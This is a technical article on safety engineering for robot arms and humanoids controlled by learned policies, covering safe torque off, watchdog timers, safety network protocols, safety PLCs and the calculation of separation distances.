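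The timed version of safe stop 1 can be slow to react to a failed stop. If a joint turning at 180° per second fails to slow down during a half-second delay, it travels 90° before losing torque, and further if the fault makes it accelerate. The version that monitors deceleration applies STO soon after the joint's speed departs from the expected curve. Werner and colleagues consider this version essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tonnes and could break loose if a faulty drive sped it up.

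In the functions with "limited" in their names, a separate monitor compares the movement with the limit while the drive's ordinary control loop controls the motor. If a learned policy's command takes a joint over its speed limit, the monitor stops the joint instead of slowing it to the permitted speed. ABB's *Typical safety functions* describes this reaction as either STO or an emergency stop. To avoid constant stops, something in the ordinary control system has to keep the policy's commands below the limit.

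A joint also overshoots its limit slightly, because the monitor takes time to detect the violation and the joint takes time to stop. An engineer who uses safely limited position to keep an arm away from a walkway has to set the limit some distance short of the walkway.

These functions need far more hardware than STO. To calculate speeds and positions reliably, a drive typically has two processors that check each other's data, and often two position sensors. Drives also differ in which functions they offer. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Safety subfunctions according to EN 61800-5-2* (2026) lists 13 functions and variants for one current drive series, but neither safely limited position nor safely limited torque.

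CENELEC's draft amendment *EN 61800-5-2:2017/prA1:2026* (2026) would restrict the use of machine learning in a drive's safety functions because, according to its summary, no proven framework exists for ensuring the safety integrity of such technology. Voting on the draft closed in May 2026, and publication is planned for September 2027. A learned policy could still send the drive ordinary motion commands, since the restriction concerns the safety functions.

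All the monitoring functions ultimately depend on STO. A faulty drive may be unable to brake or hold the motor, so removing torque is usually the only reaction left. Werner and colleagues knew of no drive with redundant control and power stages that would keep the motor working after a fault. A drive can therefore guarantee to a high safety rating that a motor has no torque, but not that torque will be available.

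### Stopping 6, 30 or 50 joints together

A six-joint arm has six motors that must stop together. *Humanoid Robot Safety*, a case study from the drive electronics maker Synapticon, reports that humanoids have 30 or more joints.

If a failure to stop any one joint could injure someone, the failure rates of all the drives add up. With Aerotech's upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for each drive, six joints total 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, well below the PL e limit of 10⁻⁷. Thirty joints total 9 × 10⁻⁸, which leaves only 10⁻⁸ for the sensor and the safety controller combined. Fifty total 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the function drops to PL d even though every drive qualifies for PL e.

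ISO 13849-1 partly eases this problem by letting engineers assess the hazard from each machine part separately. Werner and colleagues explain that this rule came from machines on which as many as 20 different movements could injure a person in the same place. The rule is harder to justify for an arm because all its joints move the same gripper. One pair of contactors in a shared supply line avoids the addition because it counts only once, however many joints it disconnects. This is an advantage of the older method, but the charged capacitors still cause a delay.

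The joints also have to stop in a coordinated way. An internal fault in one drive has to stop every joint, because if that drive applies STO only to its own joint, the others keep moving and can swing the limp or braked joint somewhere unexpected. Even if STO acts on all the joints at once, each one coasts and brakes at its own rate, so the arm leaves its path. A safe stop 1 can keep the arm on its path if the controller coordinates the deceleration of all the joints. Pilz notes that after a safe stop 2 the joints can restart immediately, because they hold their positions and stay synchronised.

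Wiring also gets harder as a robot gains joints, because each drive has two STO inputs. A six-joint arm has 12 inputs, and a robot with 50 joints has 100. A builder can connect many inputs to the same pair of wires, but then cannot stop one limb separately, and the wires still have to pass through moving joints. Beckhoff, a German automation company, instead sends the safety commands over the data network that already connects the drives. Those drives must also stop if the messages stop arriving.

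## Watchdog timers and safety messages over a network

A networked drive detects missing messages with a *watchdog*, a timer that triggers a defined reaction if an expected signal does not arrive in time. Watchdogs also detect a processor that has stopped running its program, and they can stop a robot whose learned policy no longer sends commands.

### From a simple timer to questions and answers

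The simplest watchdog counts down from a fixed time, and the processor's program restarts the count by sending a pulse once per cycle. If the program gets stuck, the pulses stop, the count reaches zero and the watchdog resets the processor. Engineers usually set the time to cover the program's longest task plus a margin, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*.

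A watchdog can miss failures if the wrong part of the program sends the pulse. Barr described an example in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, when testifying against Toyota about a car's throttle software. A timer interrupt restarted the watchdog, and the interrupt kept running after most of the software's 24 tasks had died. The watchdog responded to the death of only one task, and the deaths of 15 tasks went undetected in at least one vehicle test. When the task that read the accelerator pedal died, the throttle could stay at its last computed setting. In one test, the car accelerated past 90 mph with its cruise control set to 68.

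A robot builder could easily repeat this mistake. If a background process on the robot's computer sends the pulses, they continue after the neural network has hung. The program should send a pulse only when the network has produced a new command.

A *windowed watchdog* also reacts to a pulse that comes too early, which can mean the program skipped steps. Many windowed watchdogs count errors and reset the processor only after several, so one slightly late cycle does not stop the machine.

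A processor can send pulses on time and still calculate wrongly. A *question-and-answer watchdog* therefore sends the processor a number and requires a reply calculated from it within the time window. In one chip from Analog Devices, the number has eight bits. The processor shifts them one place to the left and fills the empty place on the right with a 1 if an odd number of four particular bits were 1, and otherwise with a 0. For example, 10110001 becomes 01100011. The number keeps changing, so a processor that repeats an old answer fails the check.

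Texas Instruments' *Watchdog Timer* (2012) describes a chip that requires four answer bytes, in the right order, for each question. A counter rises with each wrong or late answer and falls with each good one. When the counter reaches five, the chip switches off its drive-enable output. If the errors continue after the counter has reached seven, the chip can also reset the processor.

IEC 61508 limits the diagnostic coverage an engineer may claim for each method, according to Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*.

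| Method | Faults it detects | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Simple watchdog with its own clock | The program has stopped or is late | Low |
| Windowed watchdog with its own clock | Also a program that finishes too early | Medium |
| Timing combined with a check on the order of steps | Also steps that run in the wrong order | High |

The standard does not list the question-and-answer method separately. Analog Devices argues that the method can detect more faults than those listed, because it tests whether the processor can still calculate. An engineer who claims extra coverage for it has to confirm the figure by inserting faults.

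### A separate clock and a separate path to the motor

A watchdog built into the processor chip may share the processor's clock. If that clock slows to half speed, the program and the countdown both take twice as long, so the watchdog does not react. If the clock stops, the countdown stops too. The failure of a shared power supply can also disable both the processor and the watchdog. In Compliance Magazine therefore recommends a separate watchdog chip with its own clock and a reliable power supply.

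The watchdog also needs its own way to stop the motor because a hung processor cannot carry out a stop command, and the drive may continue with its last command while the processor restarts. The drive-enable output on the Texas Instruments chip avoids this problem because it typically controls the motor's power stage directly. On a drive with safe torque off (STO), a builder could connect such an output to an STO input.

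In Compliance Magazine describes a watchdog with two outputs, in which the first might reset the processor after 100 milliseconds and the second might cut its power after 500 milliseconds. That order keeps equipment running through minor faults, but it suits a robot arm badly because a joint turning at 2 radians per second would travel 1 radian, or 57°, in 500 milliseconds. The Texas Instruments chip uses a better order for a robot, disabling the drive before it resets the processor.

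### Checks between the policy and the motors

A policy can also send commands that arrive on time but that no motor should follow, such as an angle the joint cannot reach. *Hardware Safety Layers*, a page in the documentation of the robot-learning project UniLab, describes a software layer between the policy and the motor driver that catches many of these commands. The table lists the layer's automatic checks, with illustrative numbers for a joint that can turn 2.5 radians either way.

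| Check | Example | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid numbers | The network divides zero by zero and outputs "not a number" | Reject the command |
| Range clamp | Target of 3.1 radians | Change it to 2.5 |
| Step limit of 0.04 radians | Target jumps from 0.50 to 1.30 | Reject it or change it to 0.54 |
| Rate limit of 2 radians per second | Target changes faster than this | Slow the change |
| Timeout of 60 milliseconds | No new target arrives | Hold the last safe target or enter the safe state |
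| Tilt monitor | The robot leans further than its operating range allows | Trigger a fault |

The check for "not a number" comes before the range clamp, because a clamp that only tests whether the target exceeds a limit would let that value through: the comparison is always false. The rate limit comes after the clamp, because otherwise its stored value could run far past the joint's limit and the arm would be slow to come back.

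A wrongly copied default angle or joint limit can produce targets that are still within range. In UniLab's settings for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, the software multiplies the network's output by 2.0 and adds a default angle for each joint. UniLab advises builders to load the default angles and joint limits from a generated file instead of copying them by hand. It also recommends testing the layer before connecting the motors, by sending it an invalid number and an out-of-range target and by cutting off the policy's commands mid-run.

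This layer normally runs on the robot's ordinary computer and is not safety-rated. It can reduce how often the safety system has to stop the robot, but it cannot replace that system. It checks each joint separately, so the gripper can still hit someone while every joint is within its limits. More elaborate filters, such as control barrier functions, take the whole robot's movement into account.

### How far an arm moves before the timeout

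Suppose that a policy sends 50 targets a second, one every 20 milliseconds, and that the timeout is 60 milliseconds. The network hangs while a joint is turning at 2 radians per second towards a distant target. Before the watchdog acts, the joint turns

2 × 0.06 = 0.12 radians

which moves the end of a 0.8-metre arm by 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096 metres, or about 10 centimetres. The joint then has to slow down. At a deceleration of 10 radians per second squared, this takes another 2² ÷ (2 × 10) = 0.2 radians, or 16 centimetres, so the arm travels about 26 centimetres in total.

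This calculation assumes that the network computes each target separately. The π0.5 model produces 50 targets at a time and sends them at 50 per second, so the motors could keep receiving targets on schedule for up to a second after the network hung. A watchdog that timed individual targets would not react until the batch ran out. The builder can instead time the batches, or reject any target computed from a camera image older than a set age. The age check also detects when a camera has stopped delivering images but the network keeps running.

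A watchdog detects missing or late messages, but not a wrong command that arrives on time. A policy that mistakes a worker's jacket for a tray still sends a target every 20 milliseconds. These targets may pass the range and step checks, because reaching for a jacket looks much like reaching for a tray. A question-and-answer watchdog would not help either, because the processor's arithmetic is correct.

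### What the robot should do after a timeout

The mildest reaction to a timeout is to hold the last target. This works well for an arm in free space and lets the robot resume quickly after a short gap. But the arm keeps moving towards that target even if a person is in the way, much as the Toyota throttle stayed open. Holding each joint at its measured position avoids this danger, although the arm will still press on anyone it has already trapped.

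Another option is to *damp* the joints, which means that each motor produces a torque opposing its own movement:

torque = −k × speed

The constant k sets the strength of the damping. The motors then resist movement without driving towards a target, so a person can slowly push the arm away, but gravity can also pull it down. If the load exerts a torque of 15 newton-metres and k is 30 newton-metre-seconds per radian, the joint sinks at up to 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5 radians per second. The end of a 0.8-metre arm would then come down at up to 40 centimetres per second, which is dangerous for someone underneath. Damping also requires a working drive and a correct speed measurement.

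Removing torque is the usual choice for a fixed arm with brakes, but not for an arm without them or a legged robot. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, has a software stop service that requires one or more outside programs to check in regularly and turns off motor power if any of them misses a check-in. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that cutting power abruptly makes the robot drop, and encourages developers to use a setting in which Spot first tries to stop and sit down.

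Sitting down first is safer if the outside program or the radio link has failed, because Spot's own controller still works. If that controller has failed, Spot may be unable to sit. A standing humanoid has to keep balancing after the timeout, as the Unitree G1 did when Ding and colleagues interrupted its safety link.

The service is also less strict than a hardware watchdog. Spot has been able to operate without the service since software version 3.3, according to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*.

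### Safety messages over an ordinary network

A motor stops when its STO wire loses power, but a silent network does not stop it automatically, since silence could mean that nothing has changed. Safety protocols therefore send messages continuously, even when nothing has changed, and the receiving device goes to its safe state if the messages stop.

Two such protocols, PROFIsafe and Safety over EtherCAT, use the *black-channel* principle, in which the safety assessment does not rely on the network. Ordinary cables, switches and radio links can carry the safety messages along with a policy's motion commands. The safety devices at the two ends check every safety message for errors.

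| Measure | Errors it detects |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | Missing, repeated or wrongly ordered messages |
| Watchdog | Late or missing messages |
| Connection identifier | Messages from or for the wrong device |
| Checksum | Altered data |

The EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* (2019) explains how the checks work together. The safety controller sends a message to a drive and starts a timer. The drive checks the message and replies, and the controller sends its next message only after a valid reply. The drive also runs its own timer. If either timer expires or a checksum is wrong, the connection resets and the outputs go to their safe state.

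A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from a message's contents and the receiver recalculates. PROFIsafe also uses it to protect the sequence number. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), both ends generate the same series of 32-bit numbers and include the current one in the checksum calculation without sending it. If a network switch stores a message and delivers it late, the receiver calculates with a newer number and the checksums do not match.

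Both protocols keep the probability of a dangerous failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is 1% of what SIL 3 allows for the whole safety function. The calculation allows for a network that corrupts one bit in every hundred. At that rate, even the shortest Safety over EtherCAT message, at six bytes, would arrive damaged 38% of the time, so the machine would remain safe but hardly ever run.

After a communication error, PROFIsafe replaces the normal data with zeros, which usually remove power. Some equipment needs a different safe state. A burner's fan, for example, has to keep turning. For these devices, the protocol has a separate signal that activates a safe state defined in the device. A balancing robot could use this signal to start a controlled stop, but the protocol cannot make that stop reliable.

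PROFIsafe protects messages only while they travel between devices. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, the robot receives its stop messages on an ordinary onboard computer. That computer could receive a message correctly and still fail to act on it, so the robot's end of the link has no safety rating.

Checksums do not stop a deliberate attack, because an attacker who knows the method can calculate a valid one. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International therefore requires PROFIsafe networks to be inside protected zones, with firewalls or encrypted connections at the boundaries.

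### False stops against reaction time

A short timeout stops the robot sooner after a real failure but causes more false stops. In the arm example, a 60-millisecond timeout expires when three targets in a row are missing. If the link loses 1% of its messages at random, the chance of losing three particular messages in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The policy sends 180,000 targets an hour, so the arm stops falsely about once every five and a half hours.

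Extending the timeout to 80 milliseconds means that four targets in a row have to go missing before it expires, which happens about once in 23 days. It also adds 3 centimetres of movement after a real failure. Radio interference often destroys several messages in a row, so the real improvement would be smaller.

PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that false stops may tempt production staff to tamper with a safety function or remove it.

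For safety networks, manufacturers give different rules of thumb:

- Lenze's *Setting the FSoE watchdog time and calculation of the reaction time* adds up the processing and communication times for Safety over EtherCAT, then adds a 20% reserve.
- SEW-Eurodrive's *Entering safety parameters* recommends at least three times the safety program's cycle time for PROFIsafe, typically 150 milliseconds or more.
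- PS-cE (2024), in *Why Should the Watchdog Time (F_WD_Time) Not Be More Than 130%*, a post on the PROFINET forum, quotes the PROFIsafe specification's advice to stay within 30% of the summed delays. The formula for the total response time assumes this limit.

That response time determines how far a light curtain has to be from the machine. For PROFIsafe, the engineer first adds up the worst-case delays of all the parts. Any one part might fail just as someone reaches in, so the engineer then adds the largest gap between a part's watchdog time and its normal worst-case delay:

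response time = sum of worst-case delays + largest (watchdog time − worst-case delay)

Ding and colleagues measured wireless delays of 30 to 39 milliseconds and used a watchdog time of up to 192 milliseconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 8 centimetres in 39 milliseconds and 38 centimetres in 192, so tolerating radio delays can require about 30 centimetres of extra space in front of the machine. Their robot stayed within range of a single access point, which avoided the delay of switching between them. A robot that walks through a whole factory would probably need a longer timeout and more space around it.

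## Safety PLCs and safety-rated robot controllers

The checks on a safety network protect a message only while it travels, so the controller that decides whether to stop the robot needs checks of its own. This controller is often a safety PLC. Like any PLC, it reads its inputs, runs a program and sets its outputs in a cycle that repeats many times a second. An ordinary PLC runs the program once per cycle and does not check the result. If electrical interference flips one bit in its memory, an output that should be off may stay on.

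### How a safety PLC checks itself

A safety PLC calculates each result twice, usually on two separate processors, and compares the answers. According to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Software and Firmware Based Safety Controllers*, each processor runs a separately compiled version of the program, stores its results in its own memory and keeps its own copy of the inputs. If the results differ, the processors shut the system down. Control Design's *What Controls Safety?* adds that separate compilers also translate the operating system, so a mistake in one compiler does not affect both processors.

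Bai, Meng and Xu compare this design with *lockstep* in *Industrial Functional Safety PLC Architecture Implementation based on TI MCU/MPU*. In lockstep, two cores on one chip run identical instructions and a circuit compares their outputs at every step. Lockstep detects a fault within one clock cycle, while two separate chips that exchange results take 10 to 100 milliseconds. But the two cores may share a clock, in which case a clock fault affects both in the same way. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend lockstep for SIL 2 and two separate chips for SIL 3.

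*Coded processing* needs only one processor. Siemens' *Programming Guideline Safety for SIMATIC S7-1200/1500* (2023) explains that the compiler generates a second, encoded version of the safety program. The processor runs the original, then the encoded version, and compares the results. The two versions work on different bit patterns, so a hardware fault is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in both.

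A very simple code multiplies every number by 97. The sum 5 + 7 then becomes 485 + 679 = 1,164, which is 97 × 12. A flipped bit changes a number by a power of two, and no power of two is divisible by 97, so the damaged result is no longer a multiple of 97 and the processor can detect the error. Commercial codes are more elaborate.

Comparing results does not catch every fault, so safety PLCs also test their individual parts:

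| Part | Test | Fault it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Extra check bits stored with the data | Flipped bits; the processor can correct a single one |
| Clock | Comparison with a second clock | The clock runs too fast or too slow |
| Inputs | Comparison of two contacts on the same button | One contact no longer opens |
| Input and output wiring | A different pulse pattern on each wire | Wrong connections and damaged cables |

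A pinched cable can connect the two wires of an emergency-stop button. If one contact then fails to open, opening the other may not stop the machine. Using a different pulse pattern on each wire lets the PLC detect the short circuit beforehand.

### A restricted language and ready-made blocks

Safety programs are deliberately simple. Siemens offers two graphical languages, lets blocks call other blocks at most eight levels deep, and advises programmers to use mainly AND and OR. It also advises against jumps, which skip part of a program when a condition holds. A memory error could cause a jump at the wrong time, so the encoded program has to calculate both possibilities in every cycle. A division by zero stops the controller unless the programmer has planned for it.

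Engineers assemble much of a safety program from ready-made function blocks, such as those for an emergency stop or a guard door. Siemens supplies a library of basic blocks that the testing organisation TÜV has checked. A company can also write its own blocks, and an assessor has to accept each one only once, however often the company reuses it. DGUV reports that programming a safety function on an ordinary PLC typically takes more effort than using a certified controller.

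All these measures protect the execution of the program. Siemens (2024) warns that "fail-safe" does not mean the program is free of errors, and that the programmer is responsible for its logic. If an engineer assigns the light curtain to the wrong robot, both versions of the program will produce the same wrong output.

### One cycle, from light beam to stop

Suppose the safety program in the tray cell starts every 20 milliseconds and takes 5 milliseconds to run, and a worker reaches through the light curtain.

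1. The curtain switches off its outputs. The PLC reads the change at the start of its next cycle, up to 20 milliseconds later.
2. The original program calculates whether the arm may run: *arm enable = curtain clear AND emergency stop released AND reset done*. "Curtain clear" is now 0, so "arm enable" is 0 too.
3. The encoded program repeats the calculation.
4. The processor compares the two results.
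5. The results match, so the PLC writes the 0 to its outputs. The contactors open, or the next safety message stops the robot.

These steps take at most 25 milliseconds, plus the delays in the input and output circuits. The program uses permission signals rather than stop commands, so a broken wire stops the arm because it reads as 0, the same as a withdrawn permission.

If the two results disagree, the PLC cannot determine which is right, so it stops, switches off its outputs and records the event, even if nobody is near the robot. According to Siemens, the most frequent cause is that the ordinary program or an operator panel changed a value while the safety program was reading it, so the two versions worked with different numbers. Broken parts and interference are less frequent causes.

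A fault in one input or output has a more limited effect. The PLC *passivates* that channel, which means it uses 0 in place of the real value. A passivated light-curtain input stops the arm, but other machines on the same PLC can continue. After a communication fault, a person must return the channel to service. After other faults, the PLC may do so automatically if the risk assessment allows it.

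When the worker's arm leaves the curtain, the beams are clear again, but "reset done" stays at 0 until a person checks the cell and presses the reset button. This latch is necessary because a curtain detects somebody passing through it but not somebody standing behind it. CODESYS, a maker of control software, offers function blocks with an automatic restart setting, but warns that using it requires other measures to prevent an unexpected restart.

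The reset only restores permission to move. Siemens recommends that a safety stop also cancel the ordinary program's start command, so that the machine needs a new start command to move. For a learned policy, the builder should also make the policy computer discard any targets from before the stop. The worker may have moved the tray, and old targets would send the gripper to the tray's previous position.

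### The safety controller inside the arm

A light curtain can detect a person near the arm, but it doesn't measure the arm's motion. Many industrial arms therefore contain a safety controller. It uses sensors in the joints to calculate the position and speed of the joints and the tool, independently of the commands the arm receives, and stops the arm if either passes a configured limit. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* rates each of these limit functions at PL d, with a Category 3 architecture. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025) describes a comparable safety controller for ABB's robots.

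The controller has to calculate the tool's speed from all the joints together. Suppose an arm has two segments, each 0.4 metres long, and a gripper that adds 0.2 metres. When the arm is stretched out, the gripper's tip is 1.0 metre from the shoulder and 0.6 metres from the elbow. If both joints turn the same way at 1 radian per second, the tip moves at

1.0 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 metres per second

A limit of 1 radian per second on each joint would not detect that the tip is moving much faster than either joint could move it alone.

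An arm can also have two sets of limits. On Universal Robots' arms, the safety PLC can switch from normal to reduced limits, for example when somebody enters an outer zone. Universal Robots' *ProfiSafe Technical Guide for e-Series* states that the arm is within the reduced limits less than 0.5 seconds later. If it still exceeds them, the safety controller cuts the power. A gripper moving at 1.6 metres per second could travel up to 80 centimetres in that time, so the outer zone has to begin that much further away. The policy computer should also receive the signal to switch, so that it can slow the arm in time.

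### Why a wrong setting is as dangerous as a broken part

The safety controller compares the arm's movement with numbers a person entered. Suppose the engineer in the example forgets to enter the gripper's length. The controller then calculates a speed of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 metres per second while the tip moves at 1.6. Because the calculated speed is below the limit of 1.5, the controller does not stop the arm. This systematic fault affects both channels in the same way, so no self-test detects it.

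A programmed arm might never come near the limit, but a learned policy could, so its limits need more careful checking.

A *checksum* helps prevent changes to the safety settings from going unnoticed. It is a short code that the arm's software calculates from all the safety settings, so changing any setting changes the code. On Universal Robots' arms, the code has eight characters and appears at the top of the handheld control panel. The engineer also enters it in the safety PLC so the safety connection can detect when the arm's settings no longer match. Universal Robots' *UR3 User Manual* (2021) also describes a password lock for the settings.

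The safety PLC's program has similar codes, which Siemens calls signatures. If a signature changes, somebody has to revalidate the program before use. A technician who replaces a broken controller can compare the signatures to prove the program is still the same.

A wrong setting, such as an incorrect tool length, can still have a valid checksum. The engineer therefore has to test the limits on the real arm, for example by driving a joint slowly to its position limit and measuring where it stops. Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 robot standard requires manufacturers to give users more information about validating these settings.

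### Why the policy runs on a different computer

A safety PLC must finish its program within a known time because the distance to the light curtain depends on that time. Siemens' controllers record the longest run so far and stop if a run takes longer than the cycle allows. Such a time limit is practical because safety programs are small. The one for the tray cell might need a few hundred logical operations.

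A vision-language-action model with three billion parameters needs roughly six billion arithmetic operations to use each parameter once, and it uses most of its parameters many times to produce a single batch of movements. It therefore runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of calculations in parallel. The computation time can vary with the chip's temperature, its memory traffic and the other programs running on it, and manufacturers generally quote typical times rather than a guaranteed maximum. Some newer AI computers include a small safety processor, but it monitors the rest of the computer and does not run the model.

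Two GPUs could run the same network and compare results, but the results may differ slightly even when both GPUs work correctly. GPUs may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding can make the order change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. An exact comparison could therefore cause false stops, while a looser one would miss small errors. Neither comparison would catch the network's own mistakes.

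### A narrow interface

Builders therefore keep the policy on its own computer and limit what passes between it and the safety system. The interface between a safety PLC and a Universal Robots arm is a good example. The PLC sends seven on/off signals and no positions or movement commands. The table shows five of the signals. The other two are a version of the safeguard stop that acts only in automatic mode and the reset for that stop.

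| Signal | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stop | No stop |
| Safeguard stop | Stop | No stop, but an earlier stop still needs a reset |
| Limits | Reduced | Normal |
| Operating mode | Manual | Automatic |
| Reset of safeguard stop | No effect | A change from 0 to 1 resets the stop |

In each row, 0 is the more cautious value, so when the connection is lost and PROFIsafe substitutes zeros, the arm stops and the reduced limits are selected.

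A policy computer needs even less. It has to receive the enable signal and the speed limit in force, and it may send a request to move. The safety program combines this request with its own result:

*arm may move = safety enable AND policy request*

The policy cannot override a stop by mistakenly requesting movement, and mistakenly withdrawing its request only stops the arm. The policy may also request a lower speed limit, but not a higher one.

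The policy computer must have no means of changing:

- **The safety settings.** These include the limits, the tool's dimensions and the watchdog times.
- **The operating mode.** In Siemens' example, the guard door stops the machine only in automatic mode. In service mode, a hand-held enabling switch replaces it, so a policy that could change the mode could disable the door.
- **The reset.** Siemens lets operators reset a stop from a touchscreen by sending the number 6 for exactly one cycle, then a second number within a minute. A random fault is unlikely to produce this sequence, but a computer with access to the signal could do so easily.
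- **The safety program.** The policy computer should not hold its password or run the software that edits it.

Ordinary signals also need attention. In Universal Robots' example program, the commands that power on the arm and release its brakes after an emergency stop are not safety signals. They cannot cancel an active stop, but a policy computer that can send them could get the arm moving soon after someone resets the stop.

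Even a permitted request can stop the PLC if the policy computer writes it directly into data that the safety program is reading, because the two versions of the program may then read different values. Siemens recommends copying such data into a buffer before the safety program starts, so that both versions read the same value.

The safety and ordinary programs can still run on one device, as they do in Siemens' safety PLCs. Bai and colleagues describe chips with a separate safety area that has its own clock, power supply and reset. Hardware firewalls control access to this area, which can restart the rest of the chip after a fault.

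### Safety PLCs on ordinary computers

A *soft PLC* is software that does the job of a PLC on a standard computer. Coded processing allows it to carry a safety rating without a second processor. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT Safety PLC* (2017) describes one for industrial PCs that reaches SIL 3 and PL e, with a PFHD of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The PC itself can crash far more often than this, because a crash only stops its safety messages, and the output devices then switch off.

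Newer products are less tied to particular hardware. CODESYS (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had certified its virtual safety controller, which runs the original and encoded programs in turn on one processor core. *Virtual safety control now with FSoE certification* (CODESYS, 2026) reports that the SIL 3 certificate was extended to cover Safety over EtherCAT. The controller needs a 64-bit x86 processor, Linux and software for running containers (isolated packages of programs). Siemens (2025) also has a certified virtual safety PLC, and Audi uses virtual Siemens controllers with a safety function in a car body shop.

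To get a safety rating, PLC software on a computer needs a certified method of detecting the computer's errors and has to run on a platform that the certificate covers. Beckhoff publishes a list of approved configurations, and customers who use any other have to demonstrate the safety level themselves. The input and output devices must also be safety-rated, since they have to switch off when messages stop. Ding and colleagues say the soft PLC on their humanoid lacks a rating because it runs on an ordinary onboard computer, but the newer certificates suggest that special hardware is not always necessary.

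The machine also needs a suitable safe state. Every error in Beckhoff's soft PLC leads to the unpowered state, so Beckhoff approves it only for machines that are safe without power, which excludes robots that need power to balance.

Running a learned policy and a virtual safety controller on separate computers is probably better than running both on one. On a shared computer, the policy could use so much of the processor or memory that the safety program ran late, and the watchdogs would then stop the robot. People would still be safe, but frequent stops could make the robot useless for production.

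## Limiting speed, force and distance around a learned policy

A fixed arm can keep moving near people if its safety system limits its speed, its distance from people and the force of any contact. The engineer has to set these limits to protect people even when a learned policy commands the worst possible movement.

### Where a light curtain has to stand

A worker's hand keeps moving after it breaks a beam, so the arm must come to rest before the hand arrives. If the hand moves at speed K and the system needs time T to stop the arm, the hand covers K × T. Fingers can also slip some way between two beams before the curtain detects them. With C for this extra reach, the curtain has to stand at least

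S = K × T + C

from the nearest point that the arm can reach.

The formula comes from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards. The 2024 edition replaces C with a term called DDS and adds a supplement, Z, for uncertainties such as measurement errors and weakening brakes, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. K is 2 metres per second for hands and arms, and 1.6 for walking. If the distance for hands comes out above half a metre, the engineer may recalculate it with the walking speed, but the distance must still be at least half a metre.

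In the Siemens cell, the curtain, input circuit and safety controller together take up to 61 milliseconds. If the arm then needs 300 milliseconds to stop, T is 0.361 seconds, and K × T is 0.58 metres at walking speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives the added distance in millimetres as C = 8 × (d − 14) for a light curtain that detects objects at least d millimetres thick. A 30-millimetre curtain adds 128 millimetres, for a total of 0.71 metres.

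Engineers can measure T on a new machine by taking the longest of ten stops. With a learned policy, each stop should start with the arm stretched out, moving at its speed limit and carrying its heaviest load, because no fixed program rules out that combination.

The standard's speeds cover walking and reaching. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies the standard only to people aged 14 or older.

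### A distance that changes with speed

A light curtain stops the arm even if the arm is moving slowly or is far from the opening. In *speed and separation monitoring*, a sensor such as a laser scanner measures how far away people are. The arm slows down as someone approaches and stops only if they come too close.

The required distance follows from how far the person and the arm can move towards each other before the arm stops. Let P be the person's speed, R the robot's speed, t₁ the reaction time and t₂ the stopping time. During the reaction time, both move at full speed and the gap shrinks by (P + R) × t₁. The arm then brakes evenly to zero, so its average speed is R/2, while the person keeps walking. The gap shrinks by another (P + R/2) × t₂. Adding the reach allowance C and the measurement error Z gives

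S = (P + R) × t₁ + (P + R/2) × t₂ + C + Z

which is the form that *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds,

S = 2.6 × 0.1 + 2.1 × 0.3 = 0.26 + 0.63 = 0.89 metres

before the allowances. The table shows how the distance falls if the stopping time is proportional to the arm's speed.

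| Robot speed (m/s) | Stopping time (s) | Distance before allowances (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.31 |

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 of the 0.89 metres. A slower arm helps mainly because it stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to walk into it.

The calculation assumes that the arm does not speed up during the reaction time, but a learned policy may be accelerating it then. At 5 metres per second squared, the arm would start braking from 1.5 metres per second and need 0.45 seconds to stop. The distance would then be 1.34 metres instead of 0.89. According to Pilz, the 2024 edition includes a term for this acceleration. A simpler method is to use the arm's safety-rated speed limit instead of its present speed, since the safety controller stops the arm if it exceeds that limit.

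Measurement delays and errors can add a lot to the distance. Bricher and Müller located people with a depth camera and four kinds of neural network. The networks were slow enough that a person could walk up to 1.4 metres before the robot had slowed down. The networks that identify individual body parts misjudged depth by up to 15 centimetres within 4 metres of the camera, and by more than half a metre for some body parts at 6 metres.

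### Limiting the force of contact

In some jobs, a person and an arm work too close together to keep a useful distance between them. For these jobs, *power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps it mild. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification now incorporated into the 2025 robot standard.

The specification sets the limit at the onset of pain and does not allow even slight injuries (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*). It lists limits for 29 places on the body. The gripper maker Robotiq gives the maximum force on a person's fingers as 140 newtons. DGUV notes that the limits apply to contact with the tool and the workpiece as well as the robot's arm.

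The specification distinguishes an impact, in which the force rises and falls quickly, from pinching, in which the arm presses a body part against something. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* puts the pain threshold for impacts at about twice the threshold for pinching. DGUV (2019) explains that force limits apply to blunt surfaces and pressure limits to semi-sharp ones, such as a narrow edge with rounded corners. Sharp shapes are not allowed on the robot.

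For an impact, Behrens and colleagues use a simple estimate of the peak force:

F ≈ v × √(m × c)

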